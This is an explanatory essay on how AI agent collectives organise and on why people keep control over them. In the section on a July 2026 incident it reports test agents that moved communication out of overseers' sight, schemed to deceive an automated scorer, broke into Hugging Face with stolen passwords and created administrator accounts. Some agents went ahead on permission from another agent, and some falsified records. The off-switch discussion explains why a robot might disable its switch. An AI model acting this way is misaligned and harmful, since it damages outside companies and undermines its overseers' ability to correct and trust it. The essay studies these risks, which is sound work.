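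This disagreement matters in practice because, if perception is the limit, a payroll company could accidentally remove that limit by showing its agents a running total of votes instead of a list of 1,000 choices. The two studies' critical sizes are not directly comparable, though, because *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* looks for the point where *β* falls to 1, not the higher threshold for unanimity.

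Agreement can also make a group worse. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* that social influence may override the alignment of individual models. According to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, this follow-up work found that groups could unanimously make wrong decisions.

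None of the agents in the original experiment tried to deceive the others. Agreement is harder when some participants may lie or fail, a problem computer scientists call Byzantine consensus. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) test language models in that setting and note that nobody had done so systematically before.

### From a choice to a convention

A convention is more useful to a collective than a single agreement, because members can rely on it in later dealings. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues studied how conventions form. In each interaction, two agents each picked a name from a list and succeeded if the names matched. Unlike the agents in De Marzo's experiment, these agents remembered earlier interactions. Most groups had 24 members, and the researchers also tested one Llama model in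 groups of 48.

The groups developed shared names, but they settled on some names more often than others. Ashery and colleagues found that interaction amplified individual agents' preferences. With only two names available, the agents' memories already leaned clearly towards one by the third interaction. A company that tested each agent's first choice might see only a slight preference and fail to predict that the whole group would settle on one name.

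The researchers then tested whether a few agents could overturn a convention. They started with a group that had fully agreed on one name and added a committed minority, agents that always used the other name. They counted the convention as overturned when 95% of the group's most recent interactions succeeded, which for 24 agents meant at least 69 of the last 72. Since the committed agents never changed, the group could normally reach that rate only by adopting their name. A large enough minority could overturn the convention. The researchers tested groups that had settled on the name agents tended to favour and groups that had settled on the other one, since a favoured name should be harder to displace.

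These agents came slightly closer to holding one of the seven powers, the power to change the rules. They created an operational rule about which name members should use, which is a small part of that power. The researchers still decided which names were available, who belonged to the group and what counted as success.

At the payroll company, a committed minority could cause the change in the meaning of "cleared" described earlier. The engineers could restore the original meaning the same way, by adding agents that always used the word correctly. The experiment does not show how many they would need, because payroll agents have jobs to do and better reasons to keep or drop a convention than a matching name.

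### Shared worlds and social networks

Agents that share surroundings may help each other without agreeing on anything, as termites do. The SwarmWorld simulation compared 200 agents under four conditions. Without any explicit culture, agents in a shared world had a service score of 0.0446, against 0.0356 for agents that searched independently. The score was 25% higher, but the absolute difference was only 0.009, which would be good evidence of self-organisation only if it appeared consistently in repeated runs. Even then, it would show that sharing a world was useful, not that the agents had taken any power from its designers.

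Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is closer to real life but harder to interpret. Its agents post and reply to each other in public, but people set them up and can tell them what to post. If one owner asks an agent to found a religion and other owners ask theirs to join, the agents can appear to have organised themselves when they were following requests. The number of agents or posts is therefore weak evidence of self-organisation unless researchers can separate what owners requested from what agents did unprompted. Agents that choose their own topics have a little power to set goals, but their owners and the site's operators can still remove them.

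### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The strongest evidence comes from a group of agents that nobody meant to create. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It gave each agent a task from a test called ExploitGym, which required attacking a practice program and retrieving a hidden code. Some agents had the same task. The agents ran without most of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products and were supposed to work in isolation.

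Some of the tasks were impossible, which the test's creators had not intended. On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on one of them left a request for help where other agents could find it. Others replied there, and it became a message board. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks agents discussed there came from a set of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved.

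METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files there by July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Press accounts have given both figures as the number of agents involved. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most of them apparently never used the board. But among the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

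The agents were trying to pass their tests. They had found an improper way to get the hidden codes, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject any code they had not obtained in the intended way. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its code, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score. Hundreds of agents acted on the same mistaken belief for days. This resembles the unanimous errors in the conformity research, but the agents got the idea from a published description of the test, and nobody has shown that pressure from the majority made them keep believing it.

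### How the agents organised the work

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board. It divided the research among other agents, which often passed parts of their work on. While it was active, the new agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work traceable to it. Other agents later coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, so the group had no permanent leader.

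The agents using the board also developed conventions. One agent created a personal mailbox on July 9, but nobody used it. About five hours later, when the main list had become too long to read comfortably, another agent apparently had the same idea independently. About eight hours after that, an agent looked at someone else's new mailbox and copied the design for its own, which eventually received 124 entries. Ashery and colleagues studied how a convention spreads among agents that experimenters bring together, but the agents on this board were not supposed to meet.

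Agents could also announce a hold, which asked others to wait, or a veto, which rejected a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and the agent responsible for it did not answer. A second agent had a backup, but only the first was supposed to write to that location. The second agent checked how others had handled similar cases, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The first agent later returned, thanked the second for taking over, and announced that it would hold its own changes and keep watch.

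The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead because nobody had answered. Others overwrote shared work or ignored requests to pause. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By July 13, at least 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

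Some agents took risks for the group that had no benefit for themselves. An agent close to finishing its task could run an experiment that might make it fail, so that others would learn from the result. A coordinator sometimes appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them to volunteer.

Permission from another agent could also overcome an agent's objections. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised that it should not attack a real company's systems and paused. Another agent, which had no authority from OpenAI to do so, then posted permission to proceed with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Some agents refused to take part. One reasoned that the break-in was "clearly unethical", and others objected to particular tactics, such as deceiving a real person by email.

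Nobody at OpenAI told these agents to cooperate, but their training probably encouraged it. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI believes the habit of unauthorised communication spread from training tasks where collaboration was allowed, but METR did not investigate this explanation. The behaviour also depended on the test conditions. In a later experiment, OpenAI found models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

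### Which powers did they hold?

The agents exercised some part of all seven powers, although people kept a decisive part of each.

| Power | What the agents did | What people still controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Adopted the shared aims of deceiving the scorer and attacking Hugging Face | OpenAI had set the original tasks |
| Admitting members | Let any agent that found the board take part | OpenAI's researchers launched the agents |
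| Assigning work | Gave each other tasks and passed them on | OpenAI could end any agent's run |
| Judging results | Repeated each other's experiments and approved or rejected plans | OpenAI's scorer gave the final marks |
| Supplying resources | Used exposed passwords and a computer belonging to another company's customer | OpenAI ran the models and paid for them |
| Changing the rules | Introduced mailboxes, holds, vetoes and signatures | OpenAI could change or cancel the evaluation |
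| Correcting or stopping | Asked each other to wait or stop, with mixed success | OpenAI and Hugging Face could cut off access |

This pattern combines features of three stages of the payroll company. The agents assigned their own work, as at stage three, and wrote working rules, as at stage four, but they depended on OpenAI for the computers that ran them, as at stage one. OpenAI had not given them the power to assign work or write rules. It could still take those powers back, but for most of the period it did not know that it needed to.

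The incident also shows that an organisation chart can be misleading. OpenAI had given each agent a task to work on alone, but hundreds of them had put those tasks aside to work on assignments from other agents.

### How people found out

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note asking whether any other agent had a missing file. Other agents soon began leaving notes too. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have.

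OpenAI's technical report gives a more striking example. Staff linked a June 27 alert from a monitoring tool to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. By July 4, the agents had generated so much activity that the service they were using broke down. Engineers rebuilt it over the next few days, which erased the board. The leaders of the response did not understand how important the messages had been. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new board the next day.

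Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to act as well as a failure to detect. The June alert supports that description, since the staff who saw the board had evidence of coordination but did not treat it as a reason to intervene. An oversight mechanism that works technically can still fail if the people who receive its warnings do not understand them.

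The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, but it does not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16, when it still did not know who was responsible.

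OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On July 19, a separate alert led OpenAI's engineers to the agents' activity inside the company. On July 20, they found passwords that Hugging Face had already identified as stolen, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

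OpenAI had already blocked the evaluation on July 20, closed the places where the agents exchanged messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. It later paused some training and now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models during tests that use tools. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But the company improved its monitors with knowledge of this incident, so its claim may overstate how well they would catch the next one.

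### How good is the evidence?

Much of the detailed account comes from two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 agent records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. METR estimates that the agents in its records produced well over 95% of the activity on the main board between July 7 and July 13, so the count of about 1,200 is probably close.

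The investigators' accounts of why particular agents acted are less certain. They could not read that much text in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR found that its analysis agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, which may have made the group look better coordinated or better intentioned than it was. The attackers had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records, although every case that METR found was an obvious test.

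OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as July 7 to 13. METR gives June 26 to July 13, but nearly all its records date from July 7 or later. The evidence for the early message boards in May and for the agents' activity inside OpenAI after July 13 therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

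One of the investigators wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. The evidence supports treating the incident as proof that agents can form a large working group without permission. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the model was unusually persistent and had reduced safeguards, and some of the tasks were impossible.

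### No lasting, self-supporting collective

None of these cases shows a lasting collective that supplies itself and can't be stopped. The groups in the experiments existed only while researchers ran them. The group that attacked Hugging Face lasted longer and did far more, but it lost most of its members and all its main coordinators within a few minutes on July 12. It had no way to prevent this or to start replacements. It had taken passwords and used other people's computers, but it still needed OpenAI to run the models.

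Some of what the group made outlasted its members. After July 13, a later set of agents found the same board and adopted the signing method that earlier ones had invented. On July 19, agents based on a different internal model regained administrator access using material the first group had left behind. A collective could survive the loss of its members this way, as long as someone kept launching new agents and nobody removed what the old ones had left.

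An agent that earns money and buys its own computing time, like the Spore.fun agents described earlier, would have part of what the attackers lacked. But the Spore.fun agents have not shown that they can organise hundreds of members, as the attackers did. No known group has combined large-scale organisation with an independent supply of resources and a way to resist being switched off.

Even so, stopping the July group took OpenAI several days, although it owned the models and the computers. It began stopping the evaluation's active runs on July 19, and by July 23 its staff had reported that all work involving that family of models was shut down. OpenAI found another version still running and shut it down on July 29.

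## What is the case for letting a collective govern itself?

Some researchers and engineers want AI collectives to govern themselves more than they do now, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face used their skill at organising themselves to break into another company's systems. They expect such groups to survive faults better, keep their own members in line, or apply rules without waiting for people. Some philosophers also doubt that more control is always better.

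### A "democracy of AI"

Companies usually train an AI model once, at great expense, and then freeze it, so it learns nothing while people use it. Soltoggio and colleagues point out that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to develop and train, a sum few organisations can afford. They propose a collective of many smaller agents that run on devices such as cameras and vehicles, keep learning for as long as they run, and share what they learn.

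A neural network that learns tasks one after another tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sharing knowledge between agents also needs a new design. In federated learning, an existing method, phones and other devices usually send updates to a central server, which combines them into a single model. Soltoggio and colleagues propose a design without the server. An agent facing an unfamiliar task could check whether any other agent had solved it and copy the relevant knowledge. Agents could join or leave at any time.

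Soltoggio and colleagues argue that such a collective would be more resilient than one large model. A small agent's mistake does less damage than a central model's, and the other agents can learn from it without repeating it. An agent that found a defence against a new cyberattack could pass it to all the rest. They also see a political benefit, because agents that keep their own objectives could form a "democracy of AI" that offsets the power of a few large, centralised models. In a Loughborough University press release, Soltoggio is more certain, saying that the risk of domination by a few systems would fall significantly.

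This depends on how independent the agents are, and the ways of sharing knowledge that use the least bandwidth require them to be alike. In one method that Soltoggio and colleagues describe, all agents have the same fixed network, or backbone. For each task, an agent learns a "mask", which marks the parts of the network that the task needs. Masks take little bandwidth to send but only work for agents with the same backbone. Small add-ons for language models have the same limitation. Agents could exchange raw data instead, which different models can learn from, but this takes more bandwidth and may reveal private information.

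Suppose every base model has a 1% chance each year of developing a fault that disables all the agents built on it. If the 1,000 payroll agents share one base model, the chance that they all fail is 1%, the same as for a single central model. If they use ten unrelated base models, with 100 agents on each, the chance that they all fail in the same year is practically zero. But the chance that at least one group fails rises to almost 10%, so the company would have more small failures but almost no risk of a total one. Real base models would give less protection, because models from different companies tend to make some of the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found.

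A shared base model also weakens the "democracy", since the company that makes it could change every agent's behaviour with one update. Soltoggio and colleagues expect that a large collective might need hubs to gather and distribute knowledge, and whoever ran the hubs would have more influence than the rest. *Self-governing systems* lists this drift among the old problems of politics and cites the "iron law of oligarchy", the claim that every organisation tends to fall under the control of a few people, however democratically it began.

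Supporters can reply that independence comes in degrees and that designers could increase it by using several base models and accepting slower sharing. Some methods already transfer knowledge between different kinds of model. Soltoggio and colleagues recommend that agents test what they receive from others before using it and check that it fits their own objectives.

This is a reasonable answer to the engineering problem, but it supports removing a system's centre more than removing people's control. If ten companies each ran 100 agents on a different base model, and each could switch off its own agents, no single fault would be likely to stop them all and no single system would dominate. People would still control every part and know who was responsible for which agents. Soltoggio and colleagues admit that this responsibility might be unclear in a collective with no central governance.

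### Agents that learn to cooperate

Dispersing power among agents is only an improvement if the agents behave well. In *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024) looked for early evidence that agents might learn good behavior from each other. They put ten copies of the language model Claude 2.1 into a simulated "cocktail party" of 30 rounds, with no assigned roles, topics or goals. In each round, an agent could invite another to a private chat, accept or decline invitations, and talk until one of them left. The agents returned increasingly to the same partners, and pairs that talked often drifted towards subjects of their own.

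Some of these agents then played a game in pairs. Each player received $100 and decided how much to put into a shared pot. The researchers increased the pot by 30% and divided it equally. A player who contributed *c*₁ while the partner contributed *c*₂ therefore ended with

100 − *c*₁ + 0.65(*c*₁ + *c*₂)

dollars. Every dollar that a player contributes costs that player 35 cents and brings the partner 65 cents. If both contribute everything, each ends with $130, compared with $100 if both contribute nothing. But a player who contributes everything to a pot that the partner ignores ends with $65, while the partner leaves with $165.

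Agents that had not been at the party contributed $72.50 on average. Two agents from the party contributed $87.80 if they had often talked to each other and $97 if they never had. The researchers then introduced a "malicious" player, which contributed nothing, and observed later games.

| Players | Average contribution before and after meeting the malicious player | Effect on the next partner, which had not met it |
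|---|---|---|
| Fresh agents | $72.50, then $34 | Contribution fell from $80 to $27 |
| First group from the party | $100, then $79.75 | None |
| Second group from the party | $100, then $86.75 | None |

One bad partner was enough to spread distrust among the fresh agents, even to those that had never met it. The party agents suffered less damage, and it did not spread beyond the first victim. Lai and colleagues conclude that free interaction can build trust and social norms that protect a group from antisocial members.

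Their design does not rule out a simpler explanation. The fresh agents had not talked to anyone, whereas the party agents had exchanged long, warm messages about subjects such as human dignity. Language models tend to continue in the tone of the text they have just processed, so an agent that had read a kind essay alone might have been just as generous. Consistent with this explanation, the two agents that had never talked to each other contributed more than the two that had. Lai and colleagues themselves note that the models are biased towards positive, even sycophantic, conversation.

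The sample was also small. All the party players came from one group of ten, so playing the same games 20 times is little evidence of how another group would turn out. The researchers repeated the party with a newer model, Claude 3 Opus, and got consistent results. But "resistance" in this game only meant that agents kept contributing after someone had cheated them, and they had no way to expel or fine the cheat. An agent that contributed $86.75 to another game with the same cheat would end with about $70, so the trust that would protect cooperation among honest partners would also make the agent easy to exploit.

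Another experiment suggests that people can improve on what agents arrange for themselves. The agents had to use seven unrelated words in a sentence of at most 40 words. About 82% of the sentences from a single agent met the requirements, compared with 95% from pairs that the agents had formed at the party and 93% from pairs that the researchers had formed by matching agents far apart in the social network. But only the researchers' pairs wrote clearly more varied sentences than the single agent. Free interaction had made the agents different from each other, but the researchers made better use of those differences by choosing who worked together.

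Norms can also make a group more effective at doing harm. During the July 2026 attack, some agents risked failing their own tests so that others could learn from the result. Like generous players in the game, they made sacrifices for the group, but those sacrifices helped it deceive a scorer. The later experiments on conformity also found that groups could unanimously make wrong decisions. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that toxic agents could become the majority or occupy central positions, that closely connected agents could keep a false belief alive, and that betrayal by a trusted member could do more damage than an attack by a stranger.

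Lai and colleagues argue that self-regulation should complement other safety measures, with people still involved, and that agents with strong norms could warn human overseers about suspicious newcomers. This is the best use of their idea, but it requires someone outside the group who can recognise a bad norm. Recognising one may become harder if agents develop their own ways of talking. When Lai and colleagues ran the party with Gemini Pro, some agents mixed English and Chinese within a sentence.

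### Rules that act faster than people

A company could avoid relying on the agents' own norms by building its rules into the software. The engineer Rahul Chandel argues that this is the only way to keep up in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, a post on the blog of the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*. His team ran a platform that sent two million messages a second across 47 markets with different rules. Every new algorithm went through weeks of legal review, and European requirements once paused the whole operation for several weeks. A reviewer who stopped the flow for one minute would delay 120 million messages.

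Chandel calls his alternative "autonomic governance". A program checks that an algorithm meets each country's requirements before it goes live. Other programs quarantine suspicious payments immediately, or suspend trading in a cryptocurrency when prices show signs of manipulation. He reports that such systems have processed billions in value more reliably than manual review did, but he gives no figures for this comparison.

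A reader objected under the post that governance requires those who govern to be separate from those they govern. On this view, Chandel's proposal is like letting corporations write and enforce their own laws. The reader added that law and ethics depend on context and that people often disagree about them, so code cannot settle them in advance. Chandel replied that, despite his title, he did not want AI to govern itself. People would write the rules, software would carry them out, and any high-stakes case would wait for a person. If so, his proposal resembles the safety kernel in the self-driving laboratory, which also enforced limits that people had written.

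His reply explains who writes the rules but leaves it somewhat unclear who revises them. The post also calls for systems that interpret changing policies without human mediation and adjust their governance strategies to new risks. Suppose the payroll engineers write a rule that holds back any payment more than 20% above the previous month's. In December, bonuses trigger thousands of false alarms, so the agents raise the limit to 60%. If nobody lowers it in January, a 50% overpayment will go through. The agents have only adjusted a setting, but the rule no longer stops some of the overpayments the engineers wrote it to stop.

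The company could let the agents tighten the limit on their own but require an engineer's approval to loosen it. The agents could then still act quickly to stop a suspicious payment, which is when speed matters most. The engineers would still need to set a lower bound, because an agent that tightened the limit to zero would hold back every pay rise.

Built-in rules also cannot remove the slowest step in Chandel's story, the weeks his lawyers presumably spent working out whether a new algorithm was legal. A program can apply their decision millions of times a second, but someone has to make that decision first, and review it whenever the law changes.

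### When agents help to write the rules

Agents could help make rules as well as enforce them. In *Self-governing systems*, Pitt and colleagues set out what this would require. One of their examples is a shared office where people and AI agents manage the heating and lighting together. The agents learn people's habits and suggest changes, which people can accept, modify or reject. But an agent's goal of saving energy may conflict with people's need for heating while they work. Without an outside authority to settle such conflicts, the members need to agree on their own rules for compromise.

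To consent to those rules, people must understand what they are agreeing to, be able to take part and get something in return, and be able to withdraw. The group also needs records of rule-breaking that nobody can later deny, and a way to appeal penalties.

Even a group with good procedures can take power away from people. Pitt and colleagues describe software that sets the options and leaves people only to choose among them. If the payroll agents drafted three overtime policies and the engineers picked one, the engineers would make the final decision, but the agents would already have excluded every other policy. Pitt and colleagues also cite a study of participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. People with more education and spare time came to dominate the decisions. Agents that can draft proposals all night would have more time than anyone.

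Pitt and colleagues argue that human values take priority as long as AI systems are not persons, so they do not treat AI members as equal citizens. They add that any values an AI system seems to have probably come from its developers, so giving it a vote might in practice give its developers an extra one. AI involvement in some constitutional decisions might even be inherently unsafe. They prefer to combine AI's ability to analyse large amounts of data with people's experience and judgment of what matters.

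A payroll collective in which only agents made the rules would fail this test, because the workers whose wages depended on those rules would not have consented to them and could not easily withdraw. A system that takes 10,000 actions a day could still pass, since people need not debate every action. They could decide the constitutional rules slowly and let the agents make many of the operational ones.

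### Is more control always better?

In *The Control Paradox*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci (2020) observes that people often introduce a new technology to improve their control over a task and then fear that it will take control away from them. He distinguishes controlling something from having control, and delegating control from losing it. For example, an engineer who insists on approving every payroll change is controlling a great deal, but if the approvals pile up and wages arrive late, she does not have control of what she cares about. She could gain control over whether wages arrive on time by giving up control of individual changes. Chin and colleagues draw much the same distinction between controlling an AI system and controlling an outcome.

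Di Nucci compares this with politics. Voters delegate power to representatives to be governed better, but many then feel powerless, which may help explain populism. He thinks a better understanding of delegation could help. Voters can replace their representatives at the next election, and an engineer has likewise delegated a power only if she can take it back. The control paradox is therefore a good argument for moving the payroll company from its first stage to its third, but not to its fifth, where nobody could reverse the delegation.

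Chin and colleagues discuss a moral argument by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who in 2022 challenged the assumption that having control over AI is always good and losing it is always bad. People generally admire control over oneself but regard complete control over another person as wrong, as in slavery. Nyholm's main concern is robots that look and act like people. Even if such a robot is not a person, wanting to control it completely could symbolise something bad. This creates a dilemma, because giving up control might be unsafe and keeping it might be morally objectionable. Nyholm's solution is to avoid building humanlike robots without a strong reason, not to build them and set them free.

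Another philosopher, Daniela Vacek, replied in 2023 that nobody should want complete control, since a machine that people controlled in every detail would lose most of its usefulness. People reasonably want considerable control, and considerable control over someone else is often acceptable. Parents, teachers and employers have it within the limits of their roles. An employer may check that an employee's work is correct but may not interfere with her religion. In the same way, a company could control how its agents handle wages without doing anything comparable to slavery.

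Nyholm's argument applies only weakly to the payroll agents, which have no bodies or faces. It would matter much more if people had good evidence that agents had interests of their own, and people might then try to work out fair terms for living with them. Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, expects this to be far harder than securing justice among people, because humanlike artificial agents would probably have vastly different capabilities from humans. This is a much stronger reason to think carefully before creating such agents than to give up control of existing ones.

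### Freedom within limits

All of these writers would let AI systems do some things without asking permission, but none argues for a collective that no outsider can override. Chandel wants kill switches, Lai and colleagues see a role for people in the loop, and Pitt and colleagues want guardrails. Soltoggio and colleagues come closest to full self-control, because they want independent agents with no central authority. Even they see a danger that harmful knowledge could spread before people intervene, and they want agents in critical operations to meet safety standards.

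Some builders have gone further, as with the blockchain agents described earlier, whose keys even their launcher cannot use. Perhaps the best argument for removing the last human limit is that an override can be dangerous. If each of the twelve payroll engineers has a password that can command all 1,000 agents, a thief needs to steal only one password. If each password has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one is stolen that year is about 46%. A collective with no override could not be hijacked in this way.

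However, the company can greatly reduce this risk and still keep its override. If the override required any eight of the twelve engineers, the chance that thieves got enough passwords would fall to about one in 60 million. The real risk would be higher because a single break-in could expose several passwords, so the engineers would have to store them separately. They would also need to make sure eight of them could be reached the night before payday.

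## What is the case for keeping people in control?

The company has four main reasons to pay for an override that takes eight of twelve engineers, even in years when nobody uses it. People can catch the agents' mistakes, some mistakes are irreversible, people may have a right to decide how they live, and institutions may stop serving people they no longer need. These reasons justify very different amounts of control, though writers often treat them as one case for human oversight.

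### The off-switch game

In 1951, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A machine may have a reason to prevent this even if it has no survival instinct. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee is more likely to succeed if it disables its off switch, because it can't fetch anything once it is off.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked what would give a robot a reason not to disable its off switch. In their game, a robot is considering an action that has some value *U* for a person. The robot moves first and can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but is unsure what *U* is.

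Suppose a payroll agent is ready to release a change to overtime pay. It estimates an 80% chance that the change is good and worth +10 to the company, and a 20% chance that it is faulty and worth −20. Releasing it at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the agent instead waits for an engineer who always judges correctly, she will allow the change if it is good and stop it if it is faulty, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average.

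The same holds for any beliefs about *U*. With E for the average, waiting for a perfect judge is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], while the best the agent can do alone is max(E[*U*], 0), and

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The judge picks the better option in each case, but the agent has to pick one option for all cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the decision theory theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here, the information is the engineer's answer, which tells the agent whether *U* is positive.

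The agent gains from waiting for the engineer's decision only if it is unsure of *U*. If it is certain, it learns nothing from her, and if she might make a mistake, it does better to ignore her. Her decision must also depend on *U*. If she tossed a coin, waiting would be worth half of 4, and the agent would have no reason to respect her decision, because it would carry no information about *U*.

The game describes a robot whose goal is to do what the person wants, so it doesn't show that today's agents will defer to people. The agents in the July 2026 attack were trying to pass tests, and a human veto is mostly an obstacle to an agent with that aim. But a company can do the same calculation for itself, whatever its agents' goals are. In the example, the approval step doubles the average value of a release, which gives the company a reason to require approval.

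### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Now suppose the engineer is wrong with probability *e*, whichever kind of change she is looking at. Waiting is then worth

8(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 8 − 12*e*

which beats acting at once only if *e* is below one third. If waiting also costs *c*, the condition becomes 12*e* + *c* < 4. A delay that costs 1 lowers the acceptable error rate to a quarter, and with a delay that costs 4 even a perfect engineer adds nothing.

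If the engineer approves everything, waiting for her is worth 4, which is what the agent would achieve without her. If she catches every fault but also blocks half of the good changes, waiting is also worth 4. A company that counts only the faults its reviewers catch could therefore believe that a useless approval step was working perfectly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. Giving this passenger an off switch would make the trip more dangerous, because a toddler can't judge whether the car is driving badly. To model less extreme cases, they assume that a person allows an action of value *U* with probability

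*π*(*U*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*U*/*β*))

where *e* is now the mathematical constant and *β* measures how erratic the person is. Such a person errs mainly when little is at stake. With a *β* of 10, the engineer would block the good change 27% of the time but allow the faulty one only 12% of the time, and waiting would be worth about 5.4. Real reviewers may do the opposite, since the most expensive faults in a tax calculation can also be the hardest to see. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about beliefs and human error typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot would do under any others.

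For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the gain from waiting as

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here *π*′ measures how steeply the person's approval rises with the true value of the action, and *C* is the event that the person overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and the person judges well. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

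Most payroll changes are routine, and for these the first term is tiny. If the chance of a fault in the overtime change were 0.1% instead of 20%, a perfect engineer would add only 0.02 to the change's value, and an engineer who erred more than about once in 500 decisions would make things worse. So this argument supports requiring an engineer's approval for doubtful or costly actions and letting the agents take all other actions without it.

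Designers can't avoid this by making agents unsure about everything. An agent that underrates its own knowledge keeps asking and gets little done, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from. They also acknowledge that, in their game, the person is the robot's only source of information about *U*. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult them, and decide for itself. A payroll agent has plenty of other sources, including the contracts and the tax code.

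The same calculation would support using software as the judge if it made fewer mistakes than the engineers. The case for a human judge is that she knows what the company wants and is unlikely to share the agents' blind spots, whereas AI judges often share them.

### One hundred agents and one switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the two players could, at the extreme, represent the whole human race and the sum of all AI systems. But treating a collective as one robot hides some of the ways it can fail. Suppose 100 payroll agents each have a faulty change ready, and each independently waits for approval with probability 0.99. The chance that all of them wait is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one will probably act without asking.

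That is serious if a single agent can do the damage, for instance by sending every customer's bank details to the wrong address, but much less so if the damage takes several agents. If five agents each had to skip the wait before a change went out, the chance of a release without approval would be about 0.3%. A company can therefore gain more by dividing dangerous permissions among agents than by making each agent slightly more obedient.

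Correlation changes both figures. If the agents are copies of one model and either all wait or all go ahead, the chance that every agent waits rises from 37% to 99%, but in the remaining 1% of cases all 100 go ahead. The average number of disobedient agents is one either way. Correlation therefore makes damage that one agent can do rarer but far larger when it happens, and it makes damage that takes five agents about three times as likely.

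Agents also influence each other. During the July 2026 attack, one agent that had paused went ahead after another posted permission it had no authority to give. Because agents can defer to each other instead of to a person, a collective's agents need some way to check that an approval came from the engineers.

Finally, an engineer could judge every request correctly and still get a bad result. In the earlier example, forty agents each slowed the payroll run by three seconds. Each change would have passed review, because no three-second delay made anyone's wages late by itself. The relevant *U* is the value of all forty changes together, which no single request describes. To catch such a fault, the engineers need authority over the rules for the whole run, such as a limit on how long it may take.

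### Keeping a choice open

A power to intervene can be worth keeping even if people almost never use it, because some errors do permanent damage. Suppose there is a 5% chance that, within ten years, the payroll agents will start doing something the company cannot accept, and that this would cost $10 million if nobody could overrule them. A reliable veto is then worth $500,000 over the decade. If the passwords, drills and staff time cost $30,000 a year, the company spends $300,000 and comes out ahead on average, even though there is a 95% chance that it never uses the veto.

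The same arithmetic applies to fire insurance, but a veto also lets the company decide later, when it knows more. A company that keeps its veto now can still give it up after watching the agents for another year. If it gives up the veto now, it may never get it back. The later decision is better on average, by the same reasoning as in the off-switch game, as long as waiting has little downside and the company learns something in the meantime. Waiting becomes less valuable as the company becomes less uncertain, so this isn't an argument for keeping every power for ever.

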